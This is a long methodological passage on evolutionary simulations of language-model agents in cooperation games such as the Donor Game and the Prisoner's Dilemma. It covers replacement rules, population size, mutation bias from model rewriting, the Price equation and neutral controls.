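An aggressor among GPT-4o's cooperators earns 2.09 instead of 3.00, a loss of 0.91, and lowers its opponent's payoff from 3.00 to 1.55, a loss of 1.45. The condition then holds only when *N* = 2. In a pair, the aggressor earns more than its opponent, 2.09 to 1.55. With a second cooperator in the population, the cooperators average (3.00 + 1.55)/2 = 2.275, which is more than the aggressor earns.

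The usual definition of a strategy that resists invaders assumes an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, generalised it to finite populations. In a finite population, such a strategy is "spiteful", meaning that it acts to reduce competitors' payoffs as well as to increase the player's own. The smaller the population, the more spiteful the strategy is. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, recounts that in the Hawk–Dove game this means playing hawk more often.

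Simulations by Knight and colleagues in 2017 show that this advantage can disappear quickly as populations grow. They ranked 164 strategies by how often a single agent using the strategy took over a population using another. Constant defection came second in populations of two, 43rd in populations of three and 94th in populations of 12. The best invaders in larger populations were generally strategies that never defected first but retaliated when others did. They conclude that one can infer little about larger populations from results for two agents.

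A harmful strategy can still protect a population that already uses it. One strategy in the study starts with a fixed sequence of moves, cooperates with opponents that make the same moves and defects against everyone else. In populations of 14, a lone invader displaced it only 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 7% under drift. The invader faces an opponent that defects against it in every match, while each resident meets the invader only once.

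Another example is extortion, a strategy which ensures that its user's gain over mutual defection is χ times the opponent's, where χ is greater than 1. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared it with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in a population of *M* players. Suppose one Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player faces *M* − 1 extortioners and gains *s* against each. Each extortioner gains χ*s* from that player but nothing from the other extortioners, so it averages χ*s*/(*M* − 1), which is less than *s* once *M* exceeds 1 + χ. When players could use any strategy based on the previous round, extortion had good prospects only in populations of up to about ten, with the parameters Hilbe and colleagues used.

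The population size at which harming others stops being an advantage depends on the game. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) simulates the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other may refuse. It finds that under strong selection, spite is still less common with 100 players than with 10 or 20. Neill also describes a game in which a lone mutant outscores the residents in a population of any finite size. The mutant earns 2 points against residents, as they do against one another, but a resident earns nothing against the mutant. The residents therefore always average less than 2.

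In experiments with 12 agents, the formula helps show whether an option to punish gives agents a reason to harm others. An agent improves its position relative to the average of its 11 rivals only if it destroys more than 11 units for each unit it spends. The Donor Game's ratio of two to one is far too low for that, but punishment at that ratio can still help an agent near the cutoff overtake a single rival.

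### What ten generations can show

The rules differ in speed as well as in outcome. Keeping the top half reached fixation in one or two generations. Under the Moran process, a run that starts with four cooperators among 12 agents takes 71 generations on average to reach fixation, according to Traulsen and Hauert's formula, though they warn that such times usually vary widely.

After ten generations of the Moran process, only ten replacements have taken place, and the population has become uniform in 2% of runs. The expected number of cooperators has risen only from 4 to 4.06, but there are six or more cooperators in about a quarter of runs and two or fewer in another quarter. A plot of a single run could therefore suggest that selection strongly favours either type.

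Runs under the Fermi rule take longer still. According to *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), the two rules give the same chances of takeover when selection is weak, but different takeover times. With equal payoffs, an agent under the Fermi rule copies only half the time, so drift takes about twice as many steps to make the population uniform.

Replacing more agents per generation does not guarantee that selection will finish either. Suppose the program replaces all 120 agents each generation and picks parents in proportion to payoff, which biologists call the Wright–Fisher process. Ignoring drift, cooperators that start at one third of the population reach 61% after ten generations and pass 99% only after 24. Most of the rise in the first ten generations happens in the last five, because the cooperators' payoff advantage grows with their share.

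Cooperators that start at 25% rise to only 29% in ten generations, although without drift they would eventually take over completely. In a population of this size, drift has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points in a single generation, as large as the expected rise over all ten. An experimenter who stopped after ten generations could easily conclude that selection had no effect.

These differences make "ten generations" a poor measure of a run's length unless the experimenter also reports how many agents each generation replaces. Ten generations include nine replacement steps. In a population of 12, those steps bring in nine new agents under the Moran process, 54 when the program keeps the top half, and 108 when it replaces everyone. Designers who can estimate the payoffs beforehand can use the calculations above to choose a run length, and can check whether the starting population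 is close to the break-even point.

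## How new agents are made, and the control without selection

The calculations so far assume that a new agent is an exact copy of its parent. In many experiments with language models it isn't, because a model writes or rewrites the text the new agent receives. To measure how much selection contributes to a rise in cooperation, an experimenter has to know what passes from parent to offspring, how the rewriting changes it, and what happens to cooperation when the program removes and copies agents at random.

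### What a new agent inherits

| Experiment | What a newcomer inherits | What can build up over generations |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | The strategies and scores of six survivors, which it reworks | More detailed strategies |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | An attitude label (in 2026 also a choice of model), with a strategy drawn from a fixed set | Only the shares of the labels and models |
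| Pilgrim and colleagues | One parent's system prompt, rewritten | Instructions of any kind |
| Suzuki and Arita | A personality description of about ten words, usually unchanged | Changes of wording within that length |

Advice can become elaborate as agents rework it. Vallinder and Hughes print two Claude strategies, one from the first generation and one from the tenth. The opening donation rises from 40% in the first to 62% in the second. The later strategy also cuts the donation to stingy recipients, adds a small random adjustment, and gives more in the last 14% of rounds. Agents don't know how many rounds there are, so this last instruction never takes effect. The instruction appeared or spread without improving anyone's score, so growing complexity alone is not evidence that selection refined the strategies.

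With a fixed label, nothing of this kind can happen, because the model writes all the strategies before the first generation.

Rewriting can change both the length and the subject of a system prompt, so descendants can pick up instructions that no founder had. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents began with variations on a two-sentence prompt. Some descendants had instructions to double-check calculations, and others not to write a single word.

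Suzuki and Arita made inheritance more exact by storing behaviour. Their program uses the model to generate a description's 16 moves only once, then reuses those moves for every later agent with the same description. Without this storage, the same description could produce different moves each time. When Suzuki and Arita generated 50 sets of moves from each of their seven initial descriptions, the very selfish and very cooperative ones gave fairly consistent results, but the balanced ones did not. If the program had generated new moves for each agent, the offspring of a balanced parent would often have played differently from it, and selection would have had less inherited variation to act on.

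### Random mutation and rewriting by a model

Classical models usually assume uniform mutation, which favours no strategy over another. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that this assumption affects the outcome even when mutation is rare. Take two types, A and B. Let ρ_A be the probability that a single A agent takes over a population of B agents, and ρ_B the reverse. Let μ_AB be the chance that a copy of an A agent turns into B, and μ_BA the chance that a copy of a B agent turns into A. In the long run, the population spends more time as all A than as all B if

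μ_BA ρ_A > μ_AB ρ_B.

Sufficiently unequal mutation rates can therefore reverse any payoff advantage, unless selection is infinitely strong. In the worked example's population of 12, under the Moran process, a single cooperator takes over with probability 8.6%, and a single aggressor among cooperators takes over with probability 2.8%. With equal mutation rates, the population would be cooperative about 75% of the time. If rewriting turned cooperators into aggressors ten times as often as the reverse, that figure would fall to 23%. With the opposite bias, it would rise to 97%.

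The same imbalance has less effect in a larger population. In García and Traulsen's approximation for large populations, doubling the number of agents squares the imbalance needed to cancel a payoff advantage.

Mutation can also affect the outcome without favouring cooperation or defection. García and Traulsen studied eight strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each defined by three instructions: how to open, how to answer cooperation, and how to answer defection. Under uniform mutation, a strategy could turn into any of the other seven. Under the alternative, mutation changed one instruction at a time, so a strategy could turn into only three others. Neither version favours either move, but constant defection overtook Tit-for-Tat at a much lower selection strength when mutation changed one instruction at a time.

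A language model doesn't choose uniformly among the possible changes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite short programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain of rewrites had 300 steps, and every valid rewrite replaced the previous program, so there was no selection. For comparison, they ran chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program with randomly generated code.

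The random algorithm produced about 270 different programs per chain, with 143 structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as "left" or "right". With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 versions of the instruction, the median chain produced about 10 structures. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Asking for "a small mutation" led to an average of 1.7 structures over 30 chains, while asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. Models also differed, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as six programs in a chain and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning producing up to 301. The comparison between models is weaker evidence because Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction.

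Rewritten prose shows similar tendencies. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites by language models and measured properties such as toxicity, positivity and length. Texts that started far apart often moved towards the same level, which the paper calls an attractor. This effect was stronger when the instruction left the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The results after many rewrites often differed from those after one, so an experimenter cannot rule out a bias by inspecting a single rewrite.

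The models in that study are from 2024 or earlier, and neither study involves a game. But the rewriting instructions used by Vallinder and Hughes and by Pilgrim and colleagues are also open-ended. An experimenter can test such an instruction with little compute by applying it to the same strategy many times, without playing any games, and checking what strategies result.

### Dividing a change between selection and rewriting

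The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. Let *z* be a parent's value of some trait, such as the share of its resources that it donates. Let Δ*z* be the difference between its offspring's average and its own value, and let *w* be its fitness, here meaning its number of offspring divided by the population's average number. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in the average as

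Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here E is the average over all parents. The covariance measures selection and is positive if parents with higher values leave more offspring. The remaining term measures transmission, which includes any bias in the rewriting.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. The offspring's average counts each parent's offspring in proportion to *w*, so it equals E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
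2. Subtracting the parents' average gives a change of E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
3. Because the average of *w* is 1, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

The equation follows from the definitions alone. As Gardner stresses, it exactly describes a change that has already happened, but it does not predict what a population will do.

#### When the program keeps half the agents

In a population where some agents survive, each survivor counts among its own offspring, as in the version used by *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*. If the program keeps half of the agents and each survivor is the parent of one newcomer, survivors have a fitness of 2 and the other agents have a fitness of 0. The covariance then equals the survivors' average minus the old average. Survivors keep their trait and newcomers make up half of the new population, so the transmission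 term is half the difference between newcomers and survivors:

change = (survivors' mean − old mean) + ½ (newcomers' mean − survivors' mean).

In an invented example, 12 agents donate 50% on average. The six that survive had donated 52% on average, and the six newcomers donate 58% on average, so the new average is (52 + 58)/2 = 55%. Selection accounts for 52 − 50 = 2 percentage points of the 5-point rise, and the newcomers account for the other ½ × (58 − 52) = 3.

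The average alone does not reveal this split. All three populations in the table rise from 50% to 55%.

| | Survivors' mean | Newcomers' mean | Due to selection | Due to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise donations | 52% | 58% | +2 | +3 |
| Selection only | 55% | 55% | +5 | 0 |
| Selection against generosity | 48% | 62% | −2 | +7 |

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated the same problem with 1,000 singers whose songs became simpler over 20 generations. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot details. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler. All three versions produced almost identical curves. Nettle explains that biologists can usually infer selection from a steady trend because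 the transmission term is near zero. DNA copying is faithful, and mutation is random with respect to function. People who learn from one another change what they learn in consistent directions, and so do language models that rewrite prompts.

When newcomers can see the survivors' scores, as they can in the Donor Game, a newcomer may follow only the richest survivor's advice. It is then selecting among the survivors, but the formula counts the result as transmission because it gives every survivor equal weight as a parent.

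Survivors may also behave differently in the next generation, because their strategies respond to new partners. If their average moves from 52% to 54% and newcomers donate 56%, the population's rise from 50% to 55% consists of 2 points from selection, 2 from the survivors' change in behavior and ½ × (56 − 54) = 1 from the newcomers. An experimenter who measures only actual donations can mistake a response to generous partners for a change in strategy.

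#### How far selection can carry a population

How much change can accumulate depends on how closely newcomers resemble the agents they inherit from. If newcomers donate 32% plus half of what the survivors donated, survivors at 52% have newcomers at 58%, as in the invented case. Under this rule, rewriting leaves donations unchanged only at 64%, so a population without selection moves towards 64% from above or below.

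If selection adds 2 points every generation, the population instead settles at 70%. By the tenth generation, it has risen from 50% to about 68%, compared with 63% for a population without selection. An experimenter who ran only the version with selection might credit the replacement rule with the whole rise.

In general, let *L* be the level at which rewriting changes nothing, *h* the share of a difference from *L* that newcomers inherit, and *d* the number of points that selection adds per generation. The population settles at

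*L* + *d*(1 + *h*)/(1 − *h*).

| Share of a difference that newcomers inherit | Final level without selection | Final level if selection adds 2 points per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 66% |
| Half | 64% | 70% |
| 80% | 64% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that the effect of selection stays constant, although it normally shrinks as agents become more alike. It still shows why an experimenter should measure how closely offspring resemble their parents.

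### Generous newcomers in the Donor Game

Vallinder and Hughes suspect a mutation bias, based on the best run of each model. In these runs, Claude's newcomers were frequently more generous than survivors from the previous generation, while GPT-4o's were frequently less generous. In the Price equation, the newcomers' part of the change was therefore often positive for Claude and negative for GPT-4o. Such a bias would push Claude's donations up and GPT-4o's down even if agents were removed at random.

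The evidence for this is slight, and Vallinder and Hughes call it anecdotal. Newcomers also play with different partners than the survivors did a generation earlier, and nearly all the printed strategies depend on what partners have given. Newcomers could therefore donate more just because the agents around them do, even if their strategies are no different.

To remove this problem, Vallinder and Hughes propose comparing new agents' strategies within a fixed background population, but they did not run the test. An experimenter could keep 11 agents with fixed strategies and add each survivor's strategy in turn as the twelfth, then do the same with the newcomers' strategies and compare the average donations. A consistent difference would show a bias in the rewriting step, because both groups would have faced the same partners.

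A neutral control would measure the combined effect of this leaning over all ten generations. The program would keep six agents at random and otherwise follow the same steps. Newcomers should see the same prompt, including the statement that the advice comes from the best-performing half, because that statement could influence what they write. The program should also shuffle the scores among the survivors. With the true scores, newcomers could still favour advice from the richest agents, which would reintroduce selection through the prompt.

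### A market experiment with a neutral control

Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral control in their experiment, partly because Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out a mutation bias. Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all agents received the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts. They received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

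In two versions of the market, an agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer:

- In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer.
- In the token market, it paid 1 unit for every token it produced (a token is a word or part of a word) and nothing for a wrong answer.

Rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents. The neutral control had no payments, and in every round it replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of random parents.

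Each version had ten runs, and all three versions used the same ten sets of problems. The table gives averages over the ten runs. A founding lineage is one of the 20 original agents and its descendants.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
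| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

#### Why the control matters

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the control, where payoff did not affect removal or copying. The change has a *p*-value of 0.039, or 0.117 after Pilgrim and colleagues adjust for the 12 tests they report. They therefore do not count it as significant, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out a mutation bias.

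The best estimate of the change in the control is a 29-point rise, about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The control's rise was not significant, but with only ten runs, that does not show that the change was zero. Without the control, a reader would naturally attribute all 57 points to the market. Comparing the final levels, 94% in the market and 67% in the control, isolates the effect of selection, and this difference is significant after adjustment (*p* = 0.041).

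The same bias has the opposite effect on the token market's result. Accuracy there fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the control. Without the control, rewriting's bias towards higher accuracy would have hidden about half of selection's effect. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, where the final figure of 443 was not significantly above the control's 383.

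The starting prompt may explain the direction of the bias. It contains little more than an instruction to submit a numeric answer, so most rewrites are likely to add something, and added instructions about method or care lead the model to show more working. If the starting prompt had been a long one about rigorous reasoning, the same rewriting instruction might have had no effect or lowered accuracy.

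#### Unequal numbers of rewrites

The control probably overstates how much rewriting contributed in the accuracy market, because it replaced more agents. Pilgrim and colleagues had the control remove two agents per round to match or exceed the average number removed in both markets. Judging from the number of agents in each version, about 19 newcomers per run took part in the accuracy market, compared with 48 in the control. If each rewritten newcomer had contributed equally to the control's 29-point rise, 19 of them would have produced about 11 points. Rewriting could then explain between a fifth and a half of the rise in the accuracy market.

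The payment rules explain why turnover differed between the markets. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if 80% of its answers are correct. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it loses an average of 215 units per round and soon goes bankrupt, but at 94% it makes a profit, so removals become rare. In the token market, an agent has to use no more than 100 tokens to break even. The average was still 160 in the last round, so agents kept failing.

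A better-matched control would copy the timing of removals from a market run, so each market would have its own control. If three agents went bankrupt in round 6 of the market run, the control would remove three random agents in round 6.

#### What the lineages add

Lineages disappear under random replacement too, so the token market, which replaced almost the same number of agents, should be compared with the control's average of 6.7 surviving lineages. Only 1.3 survived on average in the token market, and in eight of ten runs every agent at the end descended from one founder, which never happened in the control. Selection in the token market therefore depended heavily on a few founders whose prompts led to short answers.

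The accuracy market had 5.1 lineages left and the control had 6.7, but the market replaced fewer agents. If its 19 replacements had been random, about ten lineages should have remained. Selection therefore eliminated roughly half of the lineages that drift would have left.

#### Selection on a trait that nobody priced

The token market did not penalise wrong answers, yet accuracy collapsed. Agents that used fewer tokens wrote out less of their working and made more mistakes. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the control, so it comes from the model, not the market. Selecting for high payoffs in a game could likewise change behaviour that the score does not measure.

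The experiment used one model, its agents did not interact, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting instruction in a pilot. The experiment's accuracy figures show that a rewriting step with no goal can change a population substantially in a few dozen replacements, but they don't measure how strongly Claude's rewriting would affect cooperation.

### Personality descriptions that move in both directions

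In Suzuki and Arita's experiment, about 1.5 descriptions mutated per generation on average. For each mutation, the program chose at random whether the model should make the description more cooperative or more selfish.

Requesting changes in each direction equally often does not guarantee that the changes are equally large. In one case, the model was given a description of someone whose self-interest often overrides collective goals and asked to make it more cooperative. It wrote "Collaborative spirit with a dash of self-motivation," which is a large step for one mutation. If the model's steps towards selfishness were smaller or larger than its steps towards cooperation, the population would have a bias even though the program chose directions fairly.

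A comparison version had no personality descriptions. Each agent inherited its 16 moves directly, and a mutation flipped one or two of them at random. The game and the replacement rule stayed the same. Over 15 trials of each version, cooperation averaged 31% with personality descriptions and 50% with inherited moves. How the simulation represents and changes an agent can therefore greatly affect cooperation, even under the same replacement rule.

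The lower figure does not show that selection favoured selfishness more strongly in the version with descriptions. Random flips alone would produce tables in which about half the moves are cooperative. The initial descriptions produced cooperation after roughly 10% of histories at the selfish end and 70% at the cooperative end, so mutating descriptions alone might settle well below 50% cooperation. Both versions picked parents according to payoff, so neither is a neutral control. Picking parents at random in each version would show how much cooperation mutation produces without selection.

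Populations with personality descriptions also stagnated for longer and then changed abruptly. A new phrase can leave all 16 moves the same or alter many of them, while a flip always changes one or two. The wording of defecting populations varied greatly between trials, whereas cooperative populations shared more features. If there are more ways to describe a defector than a cooperator, mutation may produce defectors more easily.

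### How often mutation happens

The mutation rate affects cooperation separately from any bias. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied finite populations with three strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: always defect, always cooperate and Tit-for-Tat. The population cycles as Tit-for-Tat replaces constant defection, constant cooperation replaces Tit-for-Tat, and defectors take over again.

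Each change in the population's dominant strategy depends on a suitable mutant appearing. According to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single Tit-for-Tat player takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.013, slightly more than the 0.01 expected under drift. Once everyone plays Tit-for-Tat, an accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations. Unconditional cooperators avoid these losses, so they spread, and defectors can then exploit them.

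When mutation is rare, the cycle can take far longer than most experiments run. Suppose one copy in 1,000 mutates and half of the mutants that arise among defectors play Tit-for-Tat. A mutant that takes over the population then appears about once every 154,000 replacements, whereas a ten-generation Donor Game has 54 replacements. A short experiment may therefore show cooperation rising or falling during one part of the cycle but end before the trend reverses.

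The choice of possible mutants also sets the neutral benchmark. García and Traulsen point out that two of the three strategies in this model cooperate fully with their own kind, so a population would spend two thirds of its time in cooperative states even if payoffs had no effect. The average level of cooperation is evidence that selection favours cooperation only if it exceeds that figure.

More mutation can increase cooperation. When strategies depend only on the previous round, cooperation normally becomes common only if its benefit is more than twice its cost. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports high levels of cooperation at intermediate mutation rates even when the benefit barely exceeds the cost. Mutation steadily supplies different strategies, which makes a population of defectors easier to invade, and a mixed community of cooperators withstands defectors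 better than a uniform one.

More mutation does not always help. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that changing the mutation rate could switch a population between cooperation and defection, as could changing the replacement rate or how much players remember.

Mutation rates in experiments with language models range from 0.25% per gene in the 512-user simulation to a new strategy for every newcomer in the Donor Game. When a model writes every newcomer's strategy, an experimenter can lower the rate by giving some newcomers an exact copy of a survivor's strategy and using the model to rewrite strategies only for the others. Repeating the experiment with a tenth, half and all of the newcomers' strategies rewritten would show how much the result depends on mutation. Adding a neutral control at each rate would show how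 much of that dependence comes from bias.

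## Testing whether a result depends on the rule

Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In Zúñiga Bolívar's Moran runs with 12 agents, cooperative and neutral attitudes usually took over from a balanced start. In the Fermi runs of Willis and colleagues with 512 users, populations playing in groups of 64 became mostly Selfish. Both experiments used GPT-5.4 Mini. Under the default prompt and without noise, its aggressive agents took over in only 2% of the balanced Moran runs, but its Selfish users made up 65% of the larger population in the Public Goods Game.

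Zúñiga Bolívar names the replacement rule and the population size as possible explanations and leaves the question open. The designs differ in many other ways.

| | Zúñiga Bolívar | Willis and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement rule | Moran process, one agent at a time | Fermi rule, all agents at once |
| Population | 12 agents on one model | 512 users of three competing models |
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma, 1,000 rounds | Public Goods, Collective Risk and Common Pool, 20 rounds |
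| Players per game | 2 | 4 or 64 |
| What players learn about others | The opponent's moves | How many others cooperated |
| Mutation | None | 0.25% per gene |
| Instructions | Aggressive, cooperative or neutral | Collective or Selfish, each in four wordings |
| Strategies per model and attitude | 25 for each prompt style | 512 for each game |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
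| Reported outcome | Which attitude takes over | Average shares and welfare |

The number of players may well affect the result. In a two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the opponent that defected, but in a group of 64 it also hurts everyone who cooperated. Willis and colleagues note that strategies like Tit-for-Tat are harder to apply there.

### What the published payoffs suggest

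The payoffs from the Moran study allow a first check without new runs. With GPT-5.4 Mini, cooperative agents earned 1.074 points per round against aggressive agents and 3.000 against other cooperative agents. Aggressive agents earned 1.017 against other aggressive agents and 1.079 against cooperative agents. With these payoffs, cooperative agents earn more on average than aggressive agents in every mixture, whether the population has 12 agents or 512.

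Suppose these agents played the same game in a population of 512 under Willis and colleagues' rule and mutation rate, with β = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Imitation and mutation would then balance when only about 1% of agents were aggressive. This estimate leaves out neutral agents and differences between strategies with the same attitude. Even so, it suggests that the rule, population size and mutation rate do not explain the contradiction for this model. The game, group size, instructions or competing models must contribute.

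Willis and colleagues also ran a test with no replacement rule. They combined each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and measured welfare. In the Common Pool game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies reached only 50% welfare. Because no user imitated another in this test, the poor outcome comes from the strategies and the game.

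Designers can extend this test by recording the average score of agents with each attitude at each proportion. If agents with one attitude score higher on average at every proportion, the Moran process and the Fermi rule both favour that attitude, and so does top-fraction selection if luck has little effect on the scores. If the higher-scoring attitude changes with the proportion, the starting mixture and the choice of rule can decide the outcome.

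### A crossed test

A fuller test uses the same strategies throughout and varies the evolutionary settings:

1. Freeze one set of strategies for each game.
2. Reproduce both published results with one program.
3. Starting from each published design, change the rule, the selection strength, the population size and the mutation rate one at a time.
4. If a change has different effects in the two designs, run the settings in combination.

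The fourth step matters because settings can interact. Changing the rule might make little difference with 12 agents, where drift is strong, but a large difference with 512. Three values for each of the four settings give 81 combinations.

Swapping rules can accidentally change the selection strength. When payoff gaps are small, the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff acts like the Fermi rule with β equal to 1 divided by the average payoff. For an average of 2 points, that is β = 0.5. Willis and colleagues scale payoffs to between 0 and 1, so their β of 1 would equal 0.2 on the Prisoner's Dilemma scale of 0 to 5 points. Replacing this Moran process with the Fermi rule at their β would therefore also cut the selection strength by more than half.

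The runs also need to be of similar length. With 512 agents, 2,000 Fermi generations involve about a million comparisons, so a comparable Moran run needs about a million generations.

Population size limits which group sizes can be tested. A population of 12 is too small for a group of 64, and a population of 64 can form only one. Within a group playing the Public Goods Game, an agent that keeps its unit always earns more that round than one that contributes. With only one group, there are no contributors elsewhere who could do better, so tests with groups of 64 should use at least 128 agents.

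The Public Goods code takes the number of players as an input, so group size can vary while the strategies stay fixed. But the code can behave in unintended ways at sizes its author did not consider. Willis and colleagues print the strategy closest to the average of each set. Gemini's Collective example contributes unconditionally whenever the multiplier *k* is at least *n* − 1, so it would always contribute in a two-player dilemma. Claude's Selfish example contributes only if at least two opponents did, so it would always defect against a single opponent. Comparing two-player and 64-player games therefore requires new strategies for the two-player game.

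Testing whether a result depends on the instructions also requires generating new strategies, because the attitude words are part of the prompt. An experimenter could ask the same model for "aggressive" and "selfish" strategies in both kinds of game, which would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the game.

### What the test would cost

The crossed test takes little computation when strategies are written as code. One run with 512 users involves about 82 million moves, none of which requires a model query. Willis and colleagues needed one to two days to generate their strategies, then a few hours to run the evolutionary simulations on a server with 32 virtual processors. Testing another rule or value of β adds computing time but no model queries.

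The Prisoner's Dilemma takes even less computation because a set of 75 strategies has only 2,850 possible pairings. A program can play each pairing several times, store the scores and look them up in every later simulation.

When agents query a model at every move, testing a different rule requires new runs. Different agents survive under a different rule, which changes the advice that newcomers read and the partners that everyone meets, so only the first generation can be reused. Starting every rule from the same saved first generations also makes the comparison fairer, because no rule benefits from a more generous first generation.

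A Donor Game run with Vallinder and Hughes's settings takes about 1,500 queries, 1,440 for donation decisions and 66 for new strategies. At the 2024 prices given earlier, 20 runs under each of three rules and 20 under a neutral control would have cost about $817 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $552 with GPT-4o and $7 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

These figures are a poor guide to current budgets because prices have changed and models that reason at length produce more text per decision. Willis and colleagues report computing time but no price. Experimenters can estimate the cost by running one generation, which takes about 150 queries, with the model they plan to use.

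### Checks for a published study

Readers who cannot rerun an experiment can still look for four checks.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| A control draws survivors at random | Cooperation rises about as much in the control |
| Newcomers and survivors play against the same fixed population | Newcomers cooperate more than the survivors whose strategies they adapted |
| The study compares outcomes with starting shares | An attitude "wins" about as often as its starting share predicts |
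| Whole runs are the unit of analysis | Error bars are narrow, but separate runs end far apart |

The study should directly compare the final levels under selection with those in a control where survivors are chosen at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues do. A significant rise under selection and a non-significant rise in the control do not show that the two rises differ. If agents inherit only fixed labels and there is no mutation, readers can use the labels' starting shares as the control.

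Vallinder and Hughes proposed using a fixed population to test for mutation bias, but did not run the test. A gap that appears only in ordinary play is not enough to show a bias.

**Starting shares.** Without continuing mutation, the neutral benchmark for a strategy is its starting share. Zúñiga Bolívar's abstract reports 77% aggressive outcomes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% cooperative outcomes for GPT-5.4 Mini. The Gemini result is only 10 percentage points above neutral because those runs began with 67% aggressive agents, whereas the GPT runs began with 33% cooperative agents and ended 37 points above neutral. In studies with continuing mutation, the benchmark is the share that mutation alone would produce.

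**Whole runs.** Agents in the same run share ancestors and often partners, so they are not independent observations. Pilgrim and colleagues collected 15,000 answers but based their significance tests on ten runs per condition. If the results of *m* agents in a run have a correlation of ρ, they contain as much information about the average as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, 20 agents count as about two. Very few runs cannot give a significant result on a rank test, however large the effect. With three runs per condition, the two-sided *p*-value is 0.10 even if every run in one condition ends above every run in the other. With five, it is 0.008.

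When hundreds of runs share one set of strategies, as in the Moran studies, the independent unit is the set. Dividing Willis and colleagues' 512 strategies per attitude into eight sets of 64 would require no new queries and would show how much the outcome varies between sets.

A comparison between two studies carries the sampling error of both. Noise reduced cooperative takeovers by an average of 13 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar estimates a standard error of about 8 points for the difference and does not claim that the newer model is less affected by noise. Running both models in the same program, with the same number of runs for each, would be a better test.

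### Choosing a rule that matches deployment

A result that changes with the rule is useful only if the experimenter can say which rule resembles the real setting. Three teams describe what their rule represents and what their model leaves out.

| Experiment | What the rule represents | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Users replace agents that do worse than their peers, or providers change those agents' prompts or models | Releases and users' decisions happen at different times, and real populations mix models |
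| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Users copy the model and attitude of more satisfied peers | Brand loyalty, switching costs and preferences unrelated to payoff |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Agents or their owners try out prompts, drop those that do badly and copy those that do well | Communication, trade and price-setting between agents |

Zúñiga Bolívar adopts the Moran process from the 2025 study and describes it as the classical model of selection in finite populations. The paper does not link the process to a particular kind of deployment, but it gives advice for deployed systems, such as starting with a non-aggressive majority where errors are common. That advice depends on whether real replacement works at all like the Moran process. A market would fit if contracts ended at random times and customers tended to choose copies of successful agents.

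Willis and colleagues are more cautious. They use their rule to find which mixtures a population tends towards, but make no claim about how long a real deployment would take to reach them.

Experimenters should also match what gets copied in the simulation to what gets copied in the setting it models. A company that runs its own agents can copy a successful prompt exactly, so improvements accumulate, whereas users who swap tips usually pass on less.

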